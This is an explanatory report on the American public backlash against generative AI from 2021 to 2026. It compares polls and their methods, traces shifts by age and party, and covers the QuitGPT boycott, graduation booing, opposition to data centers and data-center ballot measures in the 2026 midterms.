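# The public backlash against generative AI: marketing, fear of job loss and hallucinations

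## What the backlash is and how opinion is measured

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Developers train it on very large collections of existing writing, pictures or recordings, and it produces new material that follows the patterns in them. Chatbots, which converse in ordinary written language, are the best-known kind. The American company OpenAI released the most popular chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and use spread quickly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, found that 49% used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily.

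Over the same years, a backlash developed. This negative public reaction to generative AI appears in opinion (what people tell pollsters) and in action, such as protests, boycotts and votes. It is easy to overstate. Many Americans give mixed answers about AI, and a good number of frequent users expect it to do harm. The most familiar explanations for the backlash are the way companies market AI, the fear that it will take jobs, and hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. Judging whether any of these explains the backlash requires knowing what people dislike and how well surveys can measure it.

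### Four separate attitudes

Dislike of AI in general is a negative judgment of the technology as a whole, such as the view that it does more harm than good. A person can hold such a view without ever having noticed a chatbot make a mistake.

Distrust of AI's answers is narrower than the backlash as a whole. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University asked US adults how often they could trust information generated by AI. In its report, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 76% answered "only some of the time" or "hardly ever", yet 51% had used AI to research a topic. Trust had barely changed since April 2025, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. A loss of trust in AI's answers is therefore unlikely to explain that rise, at least for the country as a whole.

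Some polls measure trust in the companies and people in charge of AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten adults lack confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. On a similar question, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly. Both questions combine the few firms that build AI with the many that only use it. Quinnipiac University asked more directly about the builders. When asked whether the people leading AI's development represent their interests, 5% of respondents said yes, 47% said no, and 46% did not know enough to say. Among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 64% said no.

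Refusal to use AI is a behavior, and it is hard to count. Half of adults do not use chatbots, but that figure includes people who have never bothered to try them. Most non-users are not interested and have no plans to start, according to *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026). Some are unsure how to keep up. Meanwhile, 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 11 points more than use chatbots, so at least one adult in ten reads generative AI output without using a chatbot.

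The four attitudes are only loosely related. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, but they are also the age group most likely to expect it to harm society (48%, compared with 37% of those 50 and older).

### How surveys can mislead

Poll results depend heavily on how pollsters recruit respondents. For a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random, for example from a list of all home addresses, so that nearly everyone in the country has a known chance of selection. Anyone can join an opt-in panel. The pollster can weight the panel's answers to match the country by age, sex or education, but cannot correct for traits that nobody measured or for people who click through carelessly. In an extreme case cited in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), 20% of Americans under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth,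 compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random.

Random selection doesn't fix a bad question, though. A closed question offers a fixed list of answers, so people can't choose one the pollster left out. Quinnipiac University asked opponents of a local AI data center (a building full of the computers that run AI) whether electricity costs, water use or noise was part of their reason, and electricity costs came first, at 72%. People who opposed the building because they disliked AI itself could not say so. An open-ended question avoids this problem by letting people answer in their own words, but a researcher must then sort the replies into categories, and people tend to mention whatever is on their minds that week.

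Pollsters also have to decide whether to offer a middle answer. Many people choose one, but "equally concerned and excited" could describe someone with strong mixed feelings or someone with hardly any feelings at all. Quinnipiac University asked about the two emotions separately and found that 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must be both. Some people who choose the middle answer therefore do have mixed feelings, but it is unclear how many.

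Poll results also depend on whom the question is about, because people usually expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. An Ipsos poll in October 2026 found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, while 49% thought it was bad for them personally and 50% thought it was good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). In the Pew survey of February 2026, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years and 16% a positive one; for themselves, the figures were 31% and 23%. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a larger gap in October 2025, though they used a commercial web panel. In their survey, 49% called AI very or extremely risky for society, 35% for the average American and 24% for themselves. Expected benefits were about the same for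 all three, between 23% and 26%, so the difference was in perceived risk.

Most pollsters ask about "AI" and not about generative AI. The difference matters less than it once did, since chatbots are now what most commonly comes to mind. About one in ten people still think first of robots or science fiction, according to Pew Research Center's *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI* (2026). But a general question about "AI" also averages in uses that people like. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a pair of University of Pennsylvania surveys, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. For the creative arts, where generative AI is the obvious concern, 22% expected a positive effect and 43% a negative one.

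The little direct evidence available suggests that questions about "AI" overstate the dislike of generative AI, if anything. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked in December 2025 whether AI "programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, and 41% said good and 40% said bad. This is weak evidence, because the poll covered only registered voters and the same question had produced a 20-point positive lead in July. General polls are a fair guide to whether people feel positively or negatively about chatbots, but only a rough guide to how strongly they feel.

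### Five surveys compared

In November 2026, Roser, who founded the research website Our World in Data, published a comparison of five recent US surveys that shows how much question wording matters. He included only surveys that used probability samples. Quinnipiac called random landline and cell phone numbers, while the other four pollsters questioned members of panels that they or their suppliers had recruited at random, mostly by mail. All five weighted their results to match the adult population.

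The wording of the questions varied considerably. Pew Research Center (2026) asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel, and alternated the order of the two one-sided answers so that neither gained from its position. Gallup's question, also used the year before in Gallup (2025), begins "In your opinion, does artificial intelligence…?" and offers three answers about harm and good. The other three pollsters asked about daily life, the country and society respectively.

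| Pollster | What people had to judge | Adults and dates (2026) | Positive | Middle | Negative | Negative lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Whether AI's growing use in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both | 3,488, June 22–28 | 9% | 37% | 52% | 43 points |
| Gallup | Whether AI does more good than harm, more harm than good, or equal amounts | 3,270, May 4–11 | 9% | 52% | 39% | 30 points |
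| Quinnipiac University | Whether AI will do more good than harm, or the reverse, in "your day-to-day life" | 1,397, March 19–23 | 34% | not offered | 55% | 21 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Whether AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years will be positive, negative or equal | 1,320, June 16–July 19 | 18% | 35% | 39% | 21 points |
| Ipsos for ABC News | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 2,545, October 9–13 | 42% | none reported | 57% | 15 points |

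Across surveys of the same country within eight months, the positive share ranges from 9% to 42%. The negative share varies much less, from 39% to 57%, and is larger than the positive share every time. That consistency surprised Roser, and it is the most reliable finding in this area. The size of the negative lead ranges from 15 to 43 points depending on the question, so a headline that quotes one survey's margin mostly reflects the pollster's choice of words.

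Pew asks people to weigh their concern about AI against their excitement. Someone can be more concerned than excited and still judge AI useful on balance, so Pew's finding that 52% are more concerned does not mean that 52% dislike AI. Strong dislike is rarer. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society, though only 2% called it extremely good.

In Gallup's poll, 52% chose a middle answer. The Ipsos results have no middle group, and their positive share is 33 points higher than Gallup's and their negative share 18 points higher. If the two questions measured the same thing, people in the middle would lean toward "good" by almost two to one once they had to choose. The polls were five months apart and worded differently, so this is only weak evidence against counting the undecided as quiet opponents.

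Earlier results suggest that the negative lead is not an artifact of the surveys. In January 2019, *General attitudes toward AI*, from the research organization GovAI, reported that 41% of Americans supported the development of AI, 22% opposed it and 28% were neutral. That question also had a middle answer, and the lead was positive.

### What would show a cause

More Americans are negative than positive about AI, but that alone doesn't show why. Four kinds of evidence bear on the reasons, and each can be misleading in a different way.

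A correlation exists when dislike of AI rises or falls with some other factor. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative and 9% expected it to be positive, while among heavy users it was 29% each. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, people who dislike AI may avoid it, or a third factor, such as having an office job, may both expose people to AI and make them comfortable with it. The pattern reverses across age groups in the same survey. Only 15% of adults under 30 had not used AI that month, compared with 34% of those 65 and older, but the younger group was more negative, 47% to 30%.

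One way to test a suspected cause of the backlash is to check whether dislike rose when the cause did, but many things rise at the same time. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that Pew's measure of concern jumped between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and any cause that arrived with ChatGPT fits that date. Timing is better at ruling causes out. The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned largely the same people in late winter and again in early summer of 2026. Opposition to new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Whatever turned people against data centers in those months did not make them more pessimistic about AI as a whole. Questioning the same people again also removes the worry that a different mix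 of people answered the second time, but it cannot separate the effects of two events that happened in the same few months.

The reasons people give for disliking AI are the most direct evidence of why they dislike it, but people can be wrong about their own motives. They may have disliked AI first and found the reason later, or they may give the reason that sounds most respectable. Their answers also depend on which reasons the survey lists. Pew Research Center (2026) gave non-users of chatbots five possible reasons for not using them, and lack of interest, privacy and accuracy were common choices. Someone who chose "accuracy" may never have seen a chatbot make an error.

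In a randomized experiment, researchers decide by chance who is exposed to a suspected cause. They might show half of the participants an advertisement that exaggerates what a chatbot can do and the other half a plain one, then ask everyone the same questions about AI. Chance makes the two groups alike in everything else, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be luck comes from the advertisement. This is the only one of the four methods that isolates a cause. But it usually measures the effect of one brief exposure, minutes afterwards, on people who know they are in a study. It can show that exaggerated advertising is able to sour people on AI, but not how much of the country's actual dislike came from advertising. That also depends on how many people saw such advertisements, how often, and whether the effect lasted, which the experiment doesn't measure.

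## How opinion of AI changed from 2021 to 2026

Possible causes can be judged by their timing only if the change in opinion is dated accurately. The longest comparable series of American figures comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked its panel about concern and excitement over AI six times since November 2021. McClain and Park published the full series, and Pew gives the exact dates of each survey.

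| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Lead of concern over excitement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 19 points |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 23 points |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42 points |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 40 points |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 40 points |
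| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 43 points |

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has risen 15 points since 2021, and 14 of those points came between December 2022 and early August 2023. The December survey began about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most Americans had not yet tried it, but by August chatbots were famous. Over those months, the share who were equally concerned and excited fell ten points, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell five. Since then, no group's share has changed by more than two points from one survey to the next.

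Pew changed its methods twice during these years, but neither change affects the jump in concern, because the surveys on either side of it used the same wording and were both online. The 2021 question described AI as computer programs "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do". Pew dropped that description for the next survey, and concern moved by one point. Panel members answered only online until June 2024, and since then interviewers have reached some of them by telephone.

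The flat stretch after 2023 is less certain. The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the change between two surveys of that size has a margin of about 2.5 points (the square root of 1.8² + 1.8²). The two-point rise from 2025 to 2026 could therefore reflect no real change or a rise of four points. Nonresponse may also bias the results. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), 86% of the panelists invited in June 2026 took part, but the rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who refused to join the panel or later left it. Weighting can't fully correct for these losses. If the people who stay on the panel are, say, fonder of technology than their neighbors, every year's figure is probably off by a similar amount, which would distort the level of concern much more than the trend.

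In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, concern about AI led excitement by 19 points. The lead is now 43 points, so a little under half of it predates the products most people now think of as AI. In the GovAI survey published in January 2019, supporters of AI development outnumbered opponents. Opinion may have worsened between that survey and late 2021, or people may find it easier to support a technology's development than to feel excited about having it around.

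### The dip in Gallup's figures

Gallup runs a yearly survey with Bentley University that asks whether AI does more harm than good. The share of adults who said it did fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, almost back to its 2023 level.

Gallup's comparison starts in 2023, around the time of Pew's jump or just after it. The 2026 figure is back at the 2023 level, but Gallup has no reading from before ChatGPT to show whether that level was new. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly followed a similar but milder pattern, falling from 31% to 27% in the last year but remaining somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024.

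Gallup's figures show a dip that Pew's do not. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because an eight-point change is too large for surveys the size of Gallup's latest. A better explanation is that the two ask different questions. Pew asks about unease, and Gallup asks for a verdict on what AI does. Someone can stay uneasy about AI for years while their verdict improves and then worsens again. Answers to Quinnipiac's harm-or-good question moved in the same direction as Gallup's. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026.

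Two other polls help to date this second decline in opinion. In the Napolitan poll, a 20-point positive lead for programs like ChatGPT disappeared between July and December 2025. In the Annenberg surveys, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country did not grow between late winter and early summer 2026. Opinion of AI therefore most likely worsened during the second half of 2025 and the following winter, and the spring 2026 polls reflected that earlier change. The answers to the four questions behind this estimate don't clearly show a collapse in 2026. The questions were worded differently, and one was put only to registered voters, so the dates could be off by some months.

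The strength of feeling may have changed more than the number of critics. A person who was mildly worried in 2023 and is furious now gives Pew the same answer both times. Anger seems to have spread. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the latest survey from a Rutgers University project that tracks opinion of AI, puts the share of adults who said they were angry about AI at 30% in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024. Half said they were worried. Neither percentage is a reliable national estimate, because the researchers did not select the online sample at random, though they set quotas and weighted the answers to match the population. The 11-point rise is more reliable, provided that the same sort of people signed up both times.

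### Young adults moved, and so did their parents' generation

Pew's national average has been flat since 2023, but opinion in different age groups has moved substantially in opposite directions. The table shows the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited about AI. The last column instead shows the share of Gallup's youngest group that said AI does more harm than good.

| Year | Pew, 18–29 | Pew, 30–49 | Pew, 50–64 | Pew, 65 and over | Gallup, 18–29 |
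|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | – |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | – |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 30% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 27% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 36% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 47% |

Concern about AI rose by between 13 and 16 points in every age group in 2023. Among adults under 30, it then levelled off for a year before rising again. Between 2024 and 2026, their concern rose 16 points in Pew's surveys, and the share who believed AI does more harm than good rose 20 points in Gallup's. About half of each increase had come by 2025. In 2026, concern among under-30s passed 50% in Pew's surveys for the first time. The share of them who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 19% in 2024 and 11% in 2026.

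Some of the rise from 42% to 55% could come from turnover in the age group. About a quarter of the people aged 18 to 29 in 2023 had turned 30 by 2026, and people who were 15 to 17 in 2023 took their place. But if nobody else had changed their mind, about 94% of the newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited to produce that rise. That is implausible, so many young adults must have become warier.

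Concern among adults aged 50 to 64, by contrast, has fallen in every survey since 2023, by 12 points in all, and they are now the least concerned age group. The share who are more excited than concerned rose only from 7% to 8%, so most of the shift was to the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited". Pew's figures for a single age group have a wider margin of error than its national ones, but three falls in a row are unlikely to be due to chance.

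Gallup and Pew therefore agree about adults under 30 but disagree about how older adults' views changed over the past year. Adults under 30 are roughly a fifth of the adult population, so their 11-point rise accounts for only about two of the eight points that Gallup's national figure gained. The rest implies a rise of around seven points among people 30 and over, whereas Pew found small rises in two older groups and a fall in the third. The two series are closer over the longer period. The same arithmetic puts Gallup's figure for people 30 and over at a little above 42% in 2023 and about 37% in 2026, and Pew's data also show concern among people over 30 a few points lower than in the summer of 2023. Compared with ChatGPT's first year, then, older Americans as a whole are slightly less negative about AI and younger ones are far more negative.

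Young adults have also lost trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. In Gallup's survey, the share of under-30s with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that they are also the age group most likely to think AI will be bad for them personally. Separate research by Gallup, the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures found that Gen Z adults, born from the late 1990s on, had grown more negative about AI even as they adopted it.

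Polls that find young people favorable to AI usually use a different age cutoff. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, with data from December 2025, describes younger Americans as generally more positive. But its figure for young men, 63% favorable, covers all men under 55, so men in their forties can outweigh men in their twenties. The poll also found a clear divide by sex. Among men, 57% viewed AI favorably, while 41% of women viewed it favorably and 48% unfavorably.

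### How the parties changed places

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed, with Republicans at 50% and Democrats at 51%. Democratic concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and then by another five points, while Republican concern fell nine points from its 2023 level (Anderson and Bishop, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025).

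The change of president could explain the Republican decline, but it fits the Democratic rise poorly. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and has made American dominance in AI a goal of his government, so Republicans may have warmed to the technology and Democrats turned against it out of party loyalty. However, 15 of the 20 points of the Democratic rise came while Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president. Most of the rise was part of the 2023 jump seen in every age group.

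Since 2025 the parties have moved apart again, and Democrats are now more critical of AI than Republicans. The Rutgers researchers asked whether people had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans did. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, while confidence among all adults had hardly changed, at 46%. The sample was not random, so the precise figures deserve little weight, but other pollsters have found gaps in the same direction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on an opt-in panel, reported in September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

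Current politics probably affect opinion of AI more than anything the products do. The Rutgers question is partly about whose interest AI will serve, which depends on who regulates and owns it. Anderson and Bishop found that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats were more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a change from earlier surveys. Four months later, Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

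Opinion of AI companies also changed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that, in the Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations, Republicans and Democrats had rated AI companies about equally in 2024, but Democrats now had almost no favorable view of them. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. These figures are high for a year in which Gallup recorded a clear decline, which is a reason not to rely on people's own accounts of how their opinions have changed.

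Democrats and Republicans still largely want the same policy. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. The Associated Press's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans held this view in an October 2026 poll by AP and the research organization NORC, and describes worries about AI as crossing party lines.

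In some polls, independents are more negative about AI than either party, which complicates any account of the two parties trading places. Fox News (2026) surveyed a random sample of registered voters in April 2026 and found that 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats viewed AI unfavorably. In Navigator's poll, favorable views led by 17 points among Republicans and two points among Democrats, while unfavorable views led by eight points among independents. YouGov's independents fell between the parties, with 45% calling the risks very serious. Independents may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with national politics.

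On the Rutgers question, the two parties' opinions of AI shifted in opposite directions and cancelled out, so the national figures didn't move. Partisanship has therefore mostly changed who dislikes AI, and it explains little of the overall level of dislike.

### Americans are unusually worried

In 2025 Pew asked its question about concern and excitement over AI in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of people were more concerned than excited and 42% were equally concerned and excited, according to Tech Brew. In the United States, half of adults were more concerned and 38% were equally concerned and excited. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) also reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries.

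People in other countries can use the same chatbots and meet the same errors. If errors were the main source of concern, the United States should not be so far above the median, unless Americans use chatbots much more or notice their mistakes more often. Causes that differ between countries, such as trust in government or job security, are more likely to explain the gap. However, the survey covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether concern in other countries also jumped in 2023 or was always lower.

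## Protests, boycotts and politics

Artists and writers organized against generative AI before most Americans had tried it. From 2022, illustrators protested against image generators trained on their work without permission. In 2023 Hollywood's writers and then its actors went on strike, and both unions demanded limits on studios' use of AI. Creative workers still complain about consent and pay. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, a book about AI in the creative industries, report that nearly 800 creators signed a declaration in January 2026 with the line "Stealing our work is not innovation". They also describe a British government consultation on copyright that drew about 10,100 replies through its website. Of these, 88% wanted licensing to be the rule for AI companies, and 3% backed the government's preferred plan, which would let companies use any work whose owner had not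 opted out. Respondents chose to take part, so the 88% is evidence of how united the affected trades are, not of what the British public thinks.

### Small protests with different complaints

QuitGPT, the best-known boycott, grew rapidly after OpenAI announced a contract with the US Department of Defense around the start of March 2026. The department had just had a public standoff with OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026) reported that by March 2 the organizers claimed 1.5 million people had taken action, and a few days later the figure was 2.5 million. That total combined website pledges, social media shares and app usage data, as The Daily Ittefaq's *Over 2.5 million users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* (2026) explained. ChatGPT had more than 900 million users, so it would have lost under 0.3% of them even if all 2.5 million had left. Some people did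 leave, and NDTV's *Over 2.5 Million Users Boycott ChatGPT. Here's Why* reported that US uninstalls rose 295% from one day to the next.

The street protests were small. On March 3 protesters picketed OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with signs that read "QuitGPT" and "Sam Altman is watching you", referring to the company's chief executive (Local News Matters, 2026). Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’* put the crowd at 40 to 50. Most of the protesters interviewed for Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* used AI regularly, some of them daily, and many had switched to another company's chatbot. They objected to OpenAI's dealings with the military. Later that month nearly 200 people marched between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026), they feared what future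 AI might do and wanted every leading laboratory to stop work on its most advanced systems at the same time.

Audiences at three university graduations in May 2026 booed speakers who told graduates that AI would transform their world. The speakers were a real estate executive at the University of Central Florida on May 8, a record company executive at Middle Tennessee State University on May 9 and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, at the University of Arizona on May 15, according to Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026). At Glendale Community College in Arizona, the crowd was instead reacting to an error by AI, and booed when the president blamed a new AI system for reading out the wrong names.

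About 10,000 graduates heard Schmidt, but nobody knows how many booed or why. One Arizona graduate told Hollingsworth and Gecker (2026), in *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026*, that her university had penalized students for using AI and then invited someone who promotes it to speak. She also said people around her were shouting about Schmidt's appearance in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A Marquette University graduate, who had applied for about 30 jobs without success, said she had booed an Adobe executive because AI threatened her class's work. Other students mentioned the environment, racial bias and billionaires' wealth.

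A few people have turned to violence. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*, reports that the authorities found a manifesto in which he warned of human extinction and threatened murder. Shortly before, someone had fired 13 bullets into the house of an Indiana city councilman who supported a data center and left a "no data centers" sign at the door. Some commenters on Instagram and TikTok cheered the attack on Altman's home, but a handful of posts is not enough to tell how common that feeling is.

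### Data centers are a separate grievance

Far more people have acted against data centers than against chatbots. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a tally by the tracking group Data Center Watch cited in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg also reports that three pollsters, Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup, found that opinion turned in February and March 2026, from a roughly even split between supporters, opponents and the undecided to majority opposition.

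Support had started to fall earlier, though. Change Research (2026) asked voters about building data centers across the country and found that support fell by 20 points during 2025. Its figures appear below with results from two surveys about local building, one from Gallup, as reported in Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), and the other from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

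| Date | Pollster | Where the data centers would be | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Change Research | Across the US | 65% | 14% |
| December 2025 | Change Research | Across the US | 45% | 42% |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg | Respondent's area | 21% | 49% |
| Early March 2026 | Gallup | Respondent's area | 27% | 71% |
| April 2026 | Change Research | Across the US | 36% | 53% |
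| June–July 2026 | Annenberg | Respondent's area | 14% | 61% |

Gallup's and Annenberg's results differ by 22 points for almost the same weeks, mainly because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center. The direction of change is clearer than the level. General opinion of AI was also worsening in late 2025, so the declines in opinion of AI and of data centers may have had a common cause at first. In the spring of 2026, however, opposition to data centers kept rising while expectations of AI as a whole did not worsen.

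Higher electricity bills are the worry about data centers that people name most often. In a late October survey of voters by the polling firm TrueDot.ai, which OpenAI paid for, 23% named higher bills, 15% harm from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). Energy and water were also the leading reasons for opposition in a July Fox News poll, and dislike of AI came far lower (Alexander, 2026, *American opposition to AI grows*). University of Massachusetts researchers, who let people explain their opposition in their own words, report that 28% raised environmental damage and 15% the effect on their quality of life (Talking Points Memo, 2026, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*).

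An analysis by Harvard's Salata Institute gives less weight to electricity prices. Its researchers tested which expectations about a data center best predicted opposition to it. After they accounted for pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, the link between electricity prices and opposition shrank by about half. Quality of life was nearly three times as strong a predictor as any other expectation. The comparison slightly favors quality of life, because a person's expectations about it are close to a summary of whether they want the building nearby. Still, people may mention their bills because that reason is easy to state.

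Polls about data centers are therefore a poor measure of dislike of generative AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 60% of heavy AI users opposed a data center in their area, close to the 64% among people who had not used AI that month. Only 29% of the heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, so at least 31% opposed a local data center without holding that view. The two attitudes do overlap. ABC News reported that in its October poll with The Washington Post and Ipsos, about two-thirds opposed new data centers anywhere in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own communities. Concerns about local streets or water cannot explain opposition to distant data centers, though worry about national electricity prices could. In the same poll, 57% called AI bad for society, so at least some opponents of new data centers did not.

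### Data centers on the ballot

Opponents of data centers soon turned to local elections. On April 7, 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to require a public vote on large tax-subsidy districts of the kind that data centers use. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) called the measure the first of its kind. In June, more than 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a permanent ban on data centers, according to Inside Towers' *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban*. New York paused permits for large data centers in July, and Texas, whose Republican governor had welcomed the industry, did the same over the summer.

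In the midterm elections on November 3, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures. By Lundry's count, the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Ballotpedia, which tracks elections, counted 40 wins out of 41. These places are not typical, since residents had often forced a vote by collecting signatures against a project. But exit polls of voters as a whole also found broad opposition, with 76% in both the NBC News and CBS News polls opposed to a data center in their community. The wording of the local measures also mattered. In votes on a specific project, an average of 79% voted against it, while measures that only changed the approval procedure and never mentioned data centers averaged 51% support.

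Candidates treated support for data centers as a liability. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown unseated Senator Jon Husted after ads called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Pennsylvania, the candidates for governor attacked each other as friends of the industry, Alexander notes. Democrats with hard-line positions took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reported that political groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories.

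It is much less certain that the issue decided many races. In the NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor in their choice for Congress, but 90% said the same of government corruption and 89% of the cost of living. An experiment by TrueDot shows how much such figures depend on the way the question is asked. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked "how much" only if they said yes. Of that whole half, 33% said data centers had influenced them. Only 3% of the full sample called data centers their most important issue. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but an NBC poll in October also found 3% when it asked about the most important issue facing the country.

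It is hard to tell from the results by candidate how much data centers mattered. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then had records favorable to AI. That figure means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records, and the losers mostly held competitive districts anyway. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, cites evidence that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats little to gain. The issue may also have moved few votes. Garofalo's *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (2026), a sympathetic account of the revolt, concedes that high prices, the war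 in Iran and the usual midterm swing against the president's party all predicted a Democratic win. High prices probably also explain some of the anger about data centers.

### Are the critics a loud minority?

Some people in the industry doubt that the backlash is as large as it looks. The head of a company that makes an AI email assistant, asked about it for Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), answered, "We don't really see that." Executives at several leading laboratories were surprised to hear of the negative polls. Just before the midterms, campaign operatives from both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centers were performing poorly with voters.

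Such remarks assume that few people care enough to act, that social media and news outlets show those few out of all proportion to their number, and that most other people either don't share the critics' view or hold it only because they keep hearing it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how repetition could spread a belief in this way. In what they call an availability cascade, a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. Lichtenberg, who applies the idea to AI, points out that a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

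Few people appear to have acted on their objections. Between 40 and 50 gathered at OpenAI's door, nearly 200 joined the march, and the boycott reached at most a fraction of a percent of users. Attention also varies widely. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and his post drew more than 100 million views within days. A similar resignation from Anthropic in February had drawn about one million.

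Probability polls show that other people share the critics' view of AI. These polls choose people at random, so they are no more likely to reach someone who posts about AI all day than someone who never does. All five random-sample surveys that Roser compared found more negative than positive views, including those that offered a middle answer. People also voted against data centers by secret ballot, in towns where residents only had to vote to oppose them.

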